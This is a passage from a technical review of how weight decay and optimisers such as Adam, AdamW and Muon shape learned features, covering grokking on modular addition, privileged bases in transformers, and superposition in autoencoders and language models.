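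The trained transformer used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its scores. The loss rose significantly when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except these five. Transformers trained from four other random initializations learned the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

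The matrix from the neurons to the scores had a rank of about 10, with one cosine and one sine for each of five frequencies. This overstates the number of latent variables, because all five pairs encode the same quantity, (a + b) mod 113. Most neurons specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic function of the sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. But no neuron was a scaled copy of a, b or their sum, so an interpreter had to think of looking for sines and cosines.

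### The effect of changing the weight decay

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to study earlier checkpoints. They measured the training loss with these frequencies removed from the scores, and the loss with only these frequencies kept. In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 steps, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the network came to rely on these frequencies and the sum of its squared weights fell. The readable structure therefore formed well before the test loss dropped, which happened between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorised solution disappeared and the sum of squared weights fell sharply.

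Without weight decay, the network did not generalise, and its training performance never came to depend on particular frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also say that weaker decay slowed generalisation, but they report that it took about 3,000 steps with a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 with 3.0. The two step counts are probably swapped.

The structure can form without the delay. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately and learned the Fourier algorithm. Every network that generalised with weight decay also learned this algorithm.

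Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also led to delayed generalisation and good test accuracy, but the input embeddings were less concentrated on a few frequencies than with weight decay. On a scale where higher values mean that fewer frequencies dominate, they scored 0.19 to 0.26 with dropout and 0.55 to 0.80 with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the dropout networks may have needed more training, or that dropout requires redundancy.

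### Why low norm favours single frequencies

Early explanations focused on how much weight memorising requires compared with generalising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises one from 2023, by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. Memorising more pairs takes more weight, whereas the Fourier algorithm needs the same amount for any number of pairs. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised stops doing so when it trains further on too few examples.

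This doesn't explain why the efficient solution uses sines and cosines. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains this for a simplified network. The margin on one example is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong score, and a network's margin is the smallest of these over the dataset. Scaling up the weights increases the margin, so a fair comparison holds the weight norm fixed. As the strength of a norm penalty goes to zero, the network that minimizes cross-entropy loss plus the penalty approaches the largest possible margin for its norm.

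In their network, each hidden neuron squares its input. A neuron with weight vectors u, v and w adds (u_a + v_b)²w_c to the score of answer c. Expanding the square gives u_a², v_b² and 2u_a v_b. Only the product contributes to the margin on average, because neither a nor b alone narrows down the answer. Morwani and colleagues show that the neuron's average contribution is proportional to

Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

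where û(j) is the component of u at frequency j, and the sum runs over all nonzero frequencies. The neuron's squared norm depends on the sum of the squared components. Suppose a neuron has a single frequency, with a component of 1 in each of the three vectors, so the product is 1. Spreading the same norm equally over two frequencies reduces each component to 0.71 and each product to 0.35. The two products add up to only 0.71, so a single frequency gives a larger margin.

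By the full theorem, in every maximum-margin network, each active neuron uses one frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons. It also requires a training set that contains every pair, so it explains the form of the solution but not why the network generalises to unseen pairs. It uses an unusual norm, which adds the cubes of the neurons' norms instead of their squares. The cubes match how a neuron's output scales, since doubling all of its weights multiplies its output by eight.

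Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction with 500 neurons and p = 71. With squaring neurons and the cubic norm, almost every neuron had a single frequency, as predicted. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary L2 penalty, which the theorem does not cover, the strongest frequency in a typical neuron had about 90% of the power. Both networks used all the frequencies about equally often, so the theorem does not account for the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

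Morwani and colleagues also describe a lookup table, a network that stores each pair in two dedicated neurons. With the cubic norm fixed at 1 and the best scaling, its margin is about 0.385/N for N stored pairs. The Fourier network's margin is 0.272/(√p(p − 1)) for any N. The next table compares the two margins when N is 30% of all pairs and shows what happened when Nanda and colleagues trained transformers on that fraction of pairs.

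| p | Pairs stored | Fourier margin ÷ lookup margin | Result for transformers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53 | 843 | 1.6 | Generalised with a decay of 5 but not 1 |
| 113 | 3,831 | 2.3 | Delayed generalisation with a decay of 1 |
| 401 | 48,240 | 4.3 | Immediate generalisation |

For p = 113, the lookup table has the larger margin when there are fewer than about 1,700 training pairs, or 13% of the total. Transformers trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 steps. The architectures differ, so the thresholds need not match, but the comparison illustrates why penalising weight norm can favour memorising small datasets and generalising from large ones.

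### Generalisation without weight decay

By 2023, weight decay or some other regularisation seemed necessary for grokking in most settings. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced much of this apparent need to rounding errors. Once a network answers every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any answers. They found that this scaling dominated the updates from that point.

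The loss compares the exponentials of the scores. When the correct score is about 16 higher than the others, the other exponentials are so small that adding them to the largest one doesn't change it in 32-bit arithmetic. The computer then rounds the loss to zero, the gradient for the correct answer vanishes, and learning stalls.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. A network with two hidden layers then generalised on addition mod 113 from 40% of the pairs without weight decay, even though its weight norm rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction mod 113 reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps, without the usual delay. Generalisation on these tasks therefore requires neither weight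 decay nor a falling norm. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay works mainly by stopping the scores from growing.

A rising norm can still fit the margin explanation, because the margin can grow by more than the increase in norm alone would produce. Earlier theory shows that, once the loss is low enough, gradient descent without a penalty moves the weights of many networks towards a direction that satisfies the necessary conditions for a maximum margin. The margin in that direction may not be the largest possible, and rounding errors can stop the process early. Prieto and colleagues' main experiments track accuracy and weight norm, which are not enough to tell whether a network has learned a few clean frequencies.

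Other explanations attribute the delay to a transition from lazy to rich training, which happens only after the network has fitted the training pairs. Shallow networks with a squared-error loss can make this transition without a weight-norm penalty, but Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings.

Weight decay can determine how long the transition takes. If weights start at a large scale α and shrink as e^(−λt), they reach a scale of 1 at time (ln α)/λ. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which the delay has this form, so halving the weight decay λ doubles the delay.

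### Other penalties

Penalties other than L2 can also lead to grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a ReLU network on 40% of the pairs for addition mod 97. It generalised after a delay whether the penalty was on the L2 norm, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights) or the nuclear norm. Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose even as the network generalised. With all three, the delay was longer when the product of learning rate and penalty strength was smaller.

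Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with an L1 penalty when they trained a transformer with penalty strengths of 1, 10 and 100. Those penalties may have been too strong, since Notsawo and colleagues found that generalisation in their simpler problems required a small penalty.

In one of these simpler problems, the task is to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums. With a small L1 penalty, gradient descent fitted the sums first and found the correct list much later. With an L2 penalty alone, it converged to a list that fitted the sums but had many small nonzero entries. When started from large weights, the L2 run had a sudden late drop in test error but still did not recover the correct list. A sudden improvement therefore does not prove that a network has found the underlying structure. L2 helps with modular addition because the structured solution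 also has a low norm.

### Weight decay as a source of gradient

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) gives weight decay a different role. His theory covers networks with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. At first, the hidden features are random and most of the learning happens in the output layer. If the output layer fits the training pairs exactly, no error remains, so the hidden layer stops receiving a gradient.

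Weight decay prevents an exact fit. If a hidden neuron has activation 1 and the target is 1, the output weight settles at 1/(1 + λ), the same shrinkage as in the single penalised matrix earlier. The remaining error and the gradient that reaches the hidden neuron are both about 0.01 when λ = 0.01, and both are zero when λ = 0.

Tian shows that the remaining gradient pushes each neuron to respond similarly to pairs with the same answer, such as 5 + 4 and 1 + 1 when p = 7. For a while, each neuron learns independently by climbing an energy function that measures how strongly its activity depends on the answer. For squaring neurons with weight vectors of fixed length, trained on all pairs with odd p, Tian proves that every local maximum of this function has a single frequency. All the maxima are equally high, so a neuron's starting weights determine its frequency. Later, neurons with similar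 activity push each other apart, and the gradient shifts towards frequencies that are still missing.

In experiments with p = 71, 2,048 hidden neurons and 40% of the pairs, networks generalised with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. If the output weights start small, the kind of gradient that weight decay can produce also appears briefly early in training, before the output layer has fitted the data. Starting the output weights at zero made the networks learn features faster.

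Morwani and colleagues identify the best solution under a weak penalty, while Tian describes how gradient descent could find single frequencies without comparing the norms of complete solutions. Three 2026 papers also give weight decay an active role. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a network that first memorises with noisy features, then keeps only a few frequencies as weight decay prunes the noise. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes weight decay as a threshold for Fourier structure to form. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* attributes feature learning to weight decay and studies a ReLU network trained with plain full-batch SGD, so the question is not limited to adaptive optimisers such as AdamW.

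### How far the result extends to ordinary data

Modular addition has an exact symmetry that ordinary data lack. Adding 1 to a and to the answer turns each correct example into another correct example. Sines and cosines suit this symmetry because a shift only changes their phase. Morwani and colleagues rely on the symmetry in their proof when they give every pair equal weight. Disc images have no such symmetry, because a disc that moves past the right edge does not reappear on the left. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect separate neurons for size and position.

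The frequencies are also interchangeable. When p is prime, multiplying a, b and the answer by the same nonzero number rearranges the frequencies but leaves the task unchanged. No frequency is inherently more important than another, so different runs can learn different ones. In ordinary data, by contrast, latent variables usually differ in how strongly they affect the output, and an L2 penalty can remove the weak ones.

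Even for modular addition, the delay depends on how researchers encode the numbers. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot vectors with random 14-digit binary codes, the pairs became harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together. One-hot vectors also identify a and b exactly, so these experiments do not test whether a network can find latent variables in raw inputs such as pixels.

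Delayed generalisation also occurs outside modular addition. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic datasets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes both results to the weight norm at initialisation. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, neither of which has a hidden layer of trained neurons. The delay alone is therefore not evidence that a network has learned interpretable features.

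The margin argument also extends to some other tasks with known rules. One is sparse parity, where each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of a few of those values. Morwani and colleagues prove that, for a suitable network and norm, every active neuron in a maximum-margin solution ignores the irrelevant values and weights the relevant ones equally. Someone studying the network could identify which values matter, but each active neuron would mix all of them.

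Modular addition is a special case of group composition, which also covers tasks such as combining two ways of rearranging five objects. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar theorem for some groups, with matrix representations of the group replacing frequencies. Researchers still disagree about how trained networks compose group elements. One team concluded that the networks multiply these matrices, while another disputed some of these findings and proposed an algorithm based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of the group's elements.

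## Normalisation layers and adaptive optimisers

Most of the theory in the earlier sections assumes plain SGD and a network whose output grows when its weights grow. Large networks usually meet neither condition, and both differences change the effect of weight decay. These networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, and developers train them with Adam or another optimiser that uses past gradients to set the step size for each parameter.

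### When the size of the weights has no effect

Batch normalisation subtracts the batch average from each neuron's input and divides the result by the batch standard deviation. If the neuron's incoming weights double, the standard deviation doubles too, and the output stays the same. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) pointed out that an L2 penalty on such weights cannot make the function simpler. The network can compute the same function with arbitrarily small weights, so the penalty does not discourage keeping a weak direction, and the soft-thresholding argument fails.

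The size of the weights still affects training. For example, a neuron might output w·x/‖w‖, a simpler kind of normalisation, and training might need to raise its output for the input x = (1, 0). If w = (0.6, 0.8), the output is 0.6, and a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds (0.064, −0.048) to the weights. If w = (6, 8), the output is still 0.6, but the step is only (0.0064, −0.0048). The step is ten times shorter and the weight vector ten times longer, so the vector turns by 0.046 degrees instead of 4.6. Making the weights ten times larger therefore makes the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², a hundred times smaller. With Adam, which partly corrects for the smaller gradient, the effective rate falls only tenfold.

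Both steps are perpendicular to w, because changing the length of w doesn't change the loss. A perpendicular step always makes the vector a little longer. Without weight decay, the weights therefore keep growing and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. With decay, they settle at a length where growth and shrinkage cancel. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and the gradient has length g/‖w‖, this happens when

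2ηλ‖w‖² = η²g²/‖w‖².

The length of a step relative to the weights, ηg/‖w‖², is then √(2ηλ), the formula in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019). For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step turns the weights by about half a degree, and quadrupling λ doubles the turn. (van Laarhoven's own formula has λ in the denominator, but this looks like a slip, since his expression for the length of the weights implies √(ηλ).)

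van Laarhoven tested this with a four-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. Settings with the same effective learning rate had roughly the same test error. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every update, λ hardly mattered except at its largest values.

Varying weight decay in a batch-normalised network also varies the effective learning rate. The lower ranks that Galanti and colleagues found in ResNet-18 with stronger decay may therefore partly reflect a change in learning rate. Their rank bound still holds, because it relies on decay erasing old updates and not on a penalty that limits the function.

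### Which transformer weights are affected

In a transformer, every token has a running vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Most recent models normalise this vector just before a layer reads it. Layer normalisation computes its statistics over the whole vector, so multiplying the whole vector by a positive constant doesn't change the result. The embeddings and all the weights that write to the stream can therefore be scaled up together without changing the function, but scaling a single layer's output matrix does change it, because that layer then contributes more relative to the others.

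The matrices that read from the stream come after the normalisation, so their size matters. If an attention head has only two tokens to attend to and scores the first 1 point higher than the second, the first gets 73% of its attention. Multiplying the query matrix by 10 raises the difference to 10 points and the first token's share to more than 99.99%. A penalty on the query and key matrices therefore limits what the head can compute, and the low-rank result for their product still applies. The same is true of the value and output matrices, whose product determines how much the head adds to the stream. But if a model also normalises its queries and keys, the size of the query matrix has no effect on the scores, and the scores no longer depend only on the query-key product.

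### L2 inside Adam and decoupled decay

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and it subtracts ηm/√v from the weight. An L2 penalty adds λw to the gradient, so Adam divides this term by √v too. AdamW subtracts ηλw directly from the weight, so the decay isn't divided by √v. This is called decoupled decay.

Suppose two weights both equal 1. Their data gradients average zero, but typically have size 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The table shows how much each weight shrinks per step, on average, when η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1.

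| Method | Weight with gradients of size 10 | Weight with gradients of size 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD with L2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Adam with L2 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 |
| AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Inside Adam, the same penalty shrinks the second weight about 70 times faster than the first. In the extreme case, a weight gets no gradient from the data, for example because its input pixel is always black. The penalty is then its whole gradient, so λ cancels out of m/√v. The weight moves by the full 0.001 per step and reaches zero after about 1,000 steps, however weak the penalty. AdamW needs about 6,900 steps to halve the same weight.

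When Adam with an L2 penalty converges, the gradient of the penalised loss should be zero, so the balance condition W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ holds, as it does under SGD. AdamW is harder to analyse because it doesn't obviously minimise any penalised loss. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, its stationary points match those of an L2-penalised loss with a different penalty strength. When they trained a small transformer with AdamW, the imbalance between the value and output matrices shrank over time, and faster with stronger weight decay.

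The chain with output w₂w₁x shows why this is plausible. The gradient for w₁ is the error times w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is the error times w₁. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so while both weights are positive, they move by nearly the same amount. Without decay, Adam therefore roughly preserves w₁ − w₂, whereas gradient flow preserves w₁² − w₂². Starting from (3, 0.1) with a target product of 1, Adam ends near (3.21, 0.31) and gradient flow near (3.02, 0.33). AdamW's decay shrinks w₁ − w₂ by a fraction ηλ at each step, so the two weights eventually become nearly equal, close to the minimum weight-norm solution.

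### The norms that AdamW and Muon limit

For a general loss, the known result about AdamW involves the largest weight, not the sum of squares. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimising the training loss subject to

|w| ≤ 1/λ for every weight w.

The bound holds because Adam's steps average at most about η per weight, while decay removes ηλ|w| per step, so decay shrinks a weight larger than 1/λ faster than Adam can grow it. The theorem requires that the learning rate never increase, that its sum over all steps be infinite, and that Adam's average of squared gradients have at least as long a memory as its average of gradients.

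Xie and Li tested the bound on a two-layer transformer trained on a small set of English text, with λ = 1 and λ = 2. It held when the two moving averages used the same coefficient, and with the common settings of 0.9 and 0.95. It did not hold with the default settings of 0.9 and 0.999, because the average of squared gradients changed too slowly compared with the weight decay. They expect weights to stay well below the bound when gradient noise is large, since the noise increases the average of squared gradients and makes the steps smaller.

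With λ = 0.1, a common value for language models, the bound is 10, far above the usual size of a weight. If no weight reaches the bound, the theorem implies only that the slope of the training loss is zero, which is true of every perfect fit. This doesn't distinguish the balanced chain from an unbalanced one, so the balancing comes from the path AdamW takes.

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, has a similar bound. It averages past gradients into a matrix and sets all of that matrix's nonzero singular values to 1, so each step is equally large in every direction it uses. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that Muon with decoupled decay minimises the loss subject to a limit of 1/λ on each weight matrix's largest singular value, its spectral norm. Both results hold because each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way towards an extreme point of the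 allowed region. This is the classical Frank–Wolfe method for constrained problems, and *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes Muon this way, following Sfyraki and Wang.

Neither bound affects latent variables the way the L2 penalty does. With λ = 0.5, an L2 penalty on a two-layer network turns the singular values 4, 1 and 0.3 into 3.5, 0.5 and 0, removing the weakest direction. A spectral-norm limit of 1/λ = 2 on a single matrix gives 2, 1 and 0.3, shrinking only the strongest direction. If each matrix in a two-layer network has the same limit, the largest singular value of their product can still reach 4, so all three values stay the same.

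AdamW's bound on weight size can favour neurons that mix inputs. The minimum-norm network for diag(4, 1) has a largest weight of 2 when each neuron carries one input, but only 1.41 when a 45-degree rotation mixes the inputs. If λ = 2/3, every weight must be at most 1.5, which allows the rotated network and excludes the aligned one. At usual weight-decay strengths, the bound is too loose for this to matter.

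Weight decay may help language models partly for reasons unrelated to simpler functions. Kobayashi and colleagues describe language-model training as typically online, meaning that the model keeps seeing new text. Weight decay still lowered their model's test perplexity, and it is unlikely to do this by reducing memorisation of repeated examples when there are few repeats. In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) studied the Muon optimiser. They trace the upward drift of spectral norms without decay mainly to the weight matrices' rows growing longer. When they controlled row length directly, training became less sensitive to weight decay and worked well over a wider range of learning rates. This suggests that decay acts partly by keeping the weights at a size where the optimiser works well.

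### Adaptive steps and the order of learning

From small initial weights, gradient descent learns strong directions long before weak ones, which biases it towards low-rank solutions. Adam weakens this bias. In an idealised version of Adam, every weight moves by exactly η per step, in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a two-layer linear network learns diag(4, 1, 0.3), with one neuron per direction, initial weights of 0.01 and η = 0.001. The product of the two weights in each direction grows at the same rate until all three products reach 0.3, after about 540 steps, when the weakest direction is fully learned. The middle direction takes about 990 steps and the strongest about 1,990. Because all three directions grow together from the start, stopping early no longer gives a low-rank network.

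In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) compared nine optimisers on a task where plain gradient descent usually finds a low-rank answer. The network had to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank three from too few measurements to determine it, starting from small weights and without weight decay. Adam's solution had a relative error of 0.57 and an effective rank of 14.5, where effective rank measures how evenly the singular values are spread. A version of Adam with one step size for all the weights had an error of 0.20 and an effective rank of 5.4.

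The difference persists with smaller steps. As Singh reduced the learning rate by more than a thousandfold on four sets of aerial and satellite images, the matrix fitted by Adam remained at least 293 times further from gradient descent's than the one fitted by the shared-step version. The pattern was weaker in a small transformer, where the change in the query-key product during training had an effective rank of 17.1 with Adam, 14.2 with the shared-step version and 12.3 with SGD.

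Muon also learns weak directions early, but whether this helps depends on the data. In Singh's experiments, it recovered matrices that were exactly low-rank better than gradient descent did, but did worse once more than about 4% of the target's squared size lay outside the three main directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes networks trained on images that contained both a handwritten digit and a pixel that revealed the label. The network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. Two optimisers can therefore give different prominence to the same latent variables, even with identical training data.

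Higher rank is not always a defect. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that Muon reaches a higher effective rank than Adam or SGD in a model classification problem. In experiments with real networks, Muon's features were more robust to corrupted inputs and transferred better to new tasks.

Kobayashi and colleagues observed the low-rank effect of weight decay in attention layers under AdamW, so it isn't limited to SGD. The low-rank bias of small initial weights is less certain to hold under Adam, which tends towards higher rank. Singh left out weight decay to isolate the optimiser's own bias, so these experiments don't show how far decay can offset that tendency.

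### Neuron directions that Adam favours

An L2 penalty and plain SGD treat all rotations of a hidden layer alike, but Adam does not. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Adam's first step has the same size for both weights, so it points along (1, 1). Rotating the weights by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83), but Adam's first step still points along (1, 1) instead of rotating to point along (0, 1). Adam's step rotates with the weights only when the rotation reorders them or flips their signs.

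Singh demonstrated this with pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Both copies then trained on the same data. With SGD, they stayed equivalent apart from rounding error. With Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end their query-key products differed by 56%. In theory, Muon also keeps the copies equivalent, and in practice they drifted apart only as much as rounding error explains. Decoupled weight decay doesn't change which optimisers keep the copies equivalent, because shrinking all the weights equally commutes with rotation.

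Researchers noticed that language models prefer particular axes before they knew the cause. A transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's function, provided the matrices that read from and write to it are adjusted to match, so no coordinate of the stream should be special. But in trained models, a few coordinates have values many times larger than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that typical layers of a 200-million-parameter model had extreme values in 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates.

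They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is about 3 when the coordinates look like random Gaussian numbers, as they would after a random rotation. If 999 coordinates are standard Gaussian and one is 30, the kurtosis is about 225.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused the heavy tails in the residual stream, but they had not compared it with another optimiser. Layer normalisation alone was not the cause, because the tails remained when they removed its dependence on the axes. Rounding error was also unlikely, because rotating a trained model barely changed its loss. When they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, the stream's kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3 and performance stayed the same.

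Caples and Neuhaus made that comparison in a forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose more than 100 above the Gaussian value, whereas with SGD it stayed close to it. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a larger set of comparisons on a 130-million-parameter model. They also built OrthoAdam, which applies a random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's update and rotates the update back. The models in all but the last two rows of the table use a softmax that lets attention heads attend to nothing, and a normalisation layer with a single scale for all coordinates.

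| Training set-up | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the average of gradients) | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, eight times longer | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323 |
| OrthoAdam with a separate scale for each coordinate | 26.7 | 381 |

The first four rows support the claim that Adam causes the extreme values. The last two show that it is not the only cause, because either the ordinary softmax or separate scales can bring them back. This fits the finding that changing the normalisation layer doesn't help while Adam is still in use.

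Researchers disagree about whether Adam needs the original axes to train well. OrthoAdam matched Adam in these tests, but *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained GPT-2 significantly worse after a random rotation of the model's parameters. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also found that rotation made training worse, especially when it mixed a wider range of parameters. OrthoAdam rotates each weight matrix's gradient separately, so its narrower rotations may explain part of the disagreement.

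A special coordinate is not necessarily a latent variable. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates took extreme values whatever the input, and they regard them as artefacts of the optimiser rather than meaningful features. *S2D* (2026) treats the main directions of the weight matrices as meaningful but their extreme sizes as mostly artefacts. Someone who picks out neurons by how strongly they respond could therefore be studying artefacts of the optimiser.

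Adam's bias toward the neuron axes may still help under some conditions. It could explain why Zhou and Klindt's linear output layers aligned with the latent variables when training included weight decay.

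## Tests on sparse features, image generators and language models

Most of the theory in the earlier sections assumes that a layer has at least as many neurons as there are latent variables. Language models don't meet this condition, because they have to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens, and probably many more concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. This works because only a few concepts matter in any one text, so directions can overlap without interfering very often (superposition). In such a network, a weight penalty affects how many latent variables the hidden layer stores as well as how it arranges them.

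### Weight decay and superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this effect in a small autoencoder with n features and m hidden dimensions, where m is much smaller than n. A feature here is a latent variable that is zero in most examples. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and when active it takes a random value between 0 and 2. The network computes

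h = Wᵀx and y = max(0, Wh + b),

where b is a list of biases, and training minimises the squared difference between y and x. Row i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. Because the same matrix encodes and decodes, a feature that is active alone comes out multiplied by ‖Wᵢ‖², if its bias is zero. A row of length 1 therefore reproduces the feature, and a row of length 0 drops it.

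After training, most row lengths were close to either 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues therefore count a feature as represented if its row is longer than one half, and measure superposition by the fraction of features represented. A fraction of about m/n means the network stores one feature per dimension, while a fraction near 1 means it stores nearly all the features in overlapping directions.

The experiments used networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, trained using a modified AdamW with weight decay between −1 and 1. With small decay, the fraction was close to 1, and with large decay it fell to around m/n. This held whether the feature frequencies fell off quickly or slowly. Negative decay here pulls every row towards length 1. The main results on strong superposition use a decay of −1, so they come from actively encouraging superposition and not just from omitting weight decay.

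The thresholding that removes weak directions from a linear network explains much of this pattern. Suppose a feature has a direction to itself, its row has squared length q, and the loss includes an L2 penalty λ‖W‖². The average squared value of an active feature is 4/3, so the feature contributes

(4/3)p(1 − q)² + λq.

The best q is 1 − 3λ/(8p), or zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.01, a feature that is active in 10% of examples keeps a squared length of 0.96, and one that is active in 1% keeps 0.63. A feature that is active in only 0.3% disappears. Rare features go first because storing them takes as much weight but prevents less error. (AdamW's decay is not equivalent to this penalty, so its threshold would be different.)

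Features that share a dimension are at a further disadvantage. Suppose one hidden dimension stores two features, with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1. When only the first is active, the hidden value h is positive and ReLU sets the second output to zero. The reverse happens when only the second is active. When both are active, their values partly cancel, and the average error is as large as if the network had dropped the second feature. Storing the second feature therefore helps only when it is active alone. This disadvantage is small if both features are rare, but it grows as more features share the same dimensions. As weight decay increases, the features that share dimensions tend to disappear first, which leaves about m frequent ones.

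Linear probes also become less reliable when features share a dimension. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same case of two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly, but every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### Clean directions or rare features

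If a network stores one feature per dimension, the feature directions can be perpendicular, so that a readout for one feature picks up nothing from the others. With 1,000 features in 39 dimensions, at least one pair of directions must have a cosine of 0.16 or more, and overlaps of this size are typical of a good arrangement. A readout for one feature then picks up about 16% of the value of any other active feature.

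Weight decay removes the overlaps by dropping features. Suppose the frequency of feature i is proportional to 1/i and the network keeps the 39 most frequent of the 1,000. Each of the other 961 is rare, but together they make up 43% of all activations. Liu and colleagues found that the loss under weak superposition closely matched 4/3 times the total frequency of the dropped features. Someone interpreting this network would miss nothing, since the dropped features cannot affect its output, but the network would be much worse at its task.

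At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss, and they also improved more with extra width. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, so doubling the width m roughly halved the loss. With weak superposition and frequencies proportional to 1/i^1.2, the theory predicts that doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

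Clean feature directions do not have to align with neurons, because weight decay does not fix the rotation of the hidden layer. Neurons can respond to several features even when the feature directions are perpendicular, so Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions rather than by the behaviour of single neurons.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from its row in the final matrix, which converts the hidden vector into a score for every token. They concluded from the lengths and overlaps of these rows that the models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the test loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^0.91,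 close to the autoencoder's 1/m.

The overlaps are weak evidence that training arranged the directions well, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Tokens may also poorly represent the concepts in a model's middle layers. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues compared finished language models and did not retrain any with a different weight decay. Whatever decay the developers had used was not enough to prevent strong superposition.

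They suggest two possible reasons. Cross-entropy loss may favour giving even an unimportant token a nonzero direction, so that its score can be negative when other tokens are likely. Language models may also have enough room, since m dimensions can hold up to about m²/2 directions with equally small overlaps. With 1,000 dimensions, that is 500,000 directions, ten times the number of tokens. They recommend encouraging superposition because it lowers the loss, and they expect weight decay to work against it. Encouraging superposition would make clean directions harder to get.

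### Weight penalties on a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also leave the features in superposition and try to separate them afterwards with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the original model's activations. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which must be zero. It then reconstructs the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one for each active latent. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature of the original model.

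Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds often learn substantially different directions, so it is unclear which directions, if any, belong to the model. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Agreement between seeds is a useful extra check because random directions would not agree.

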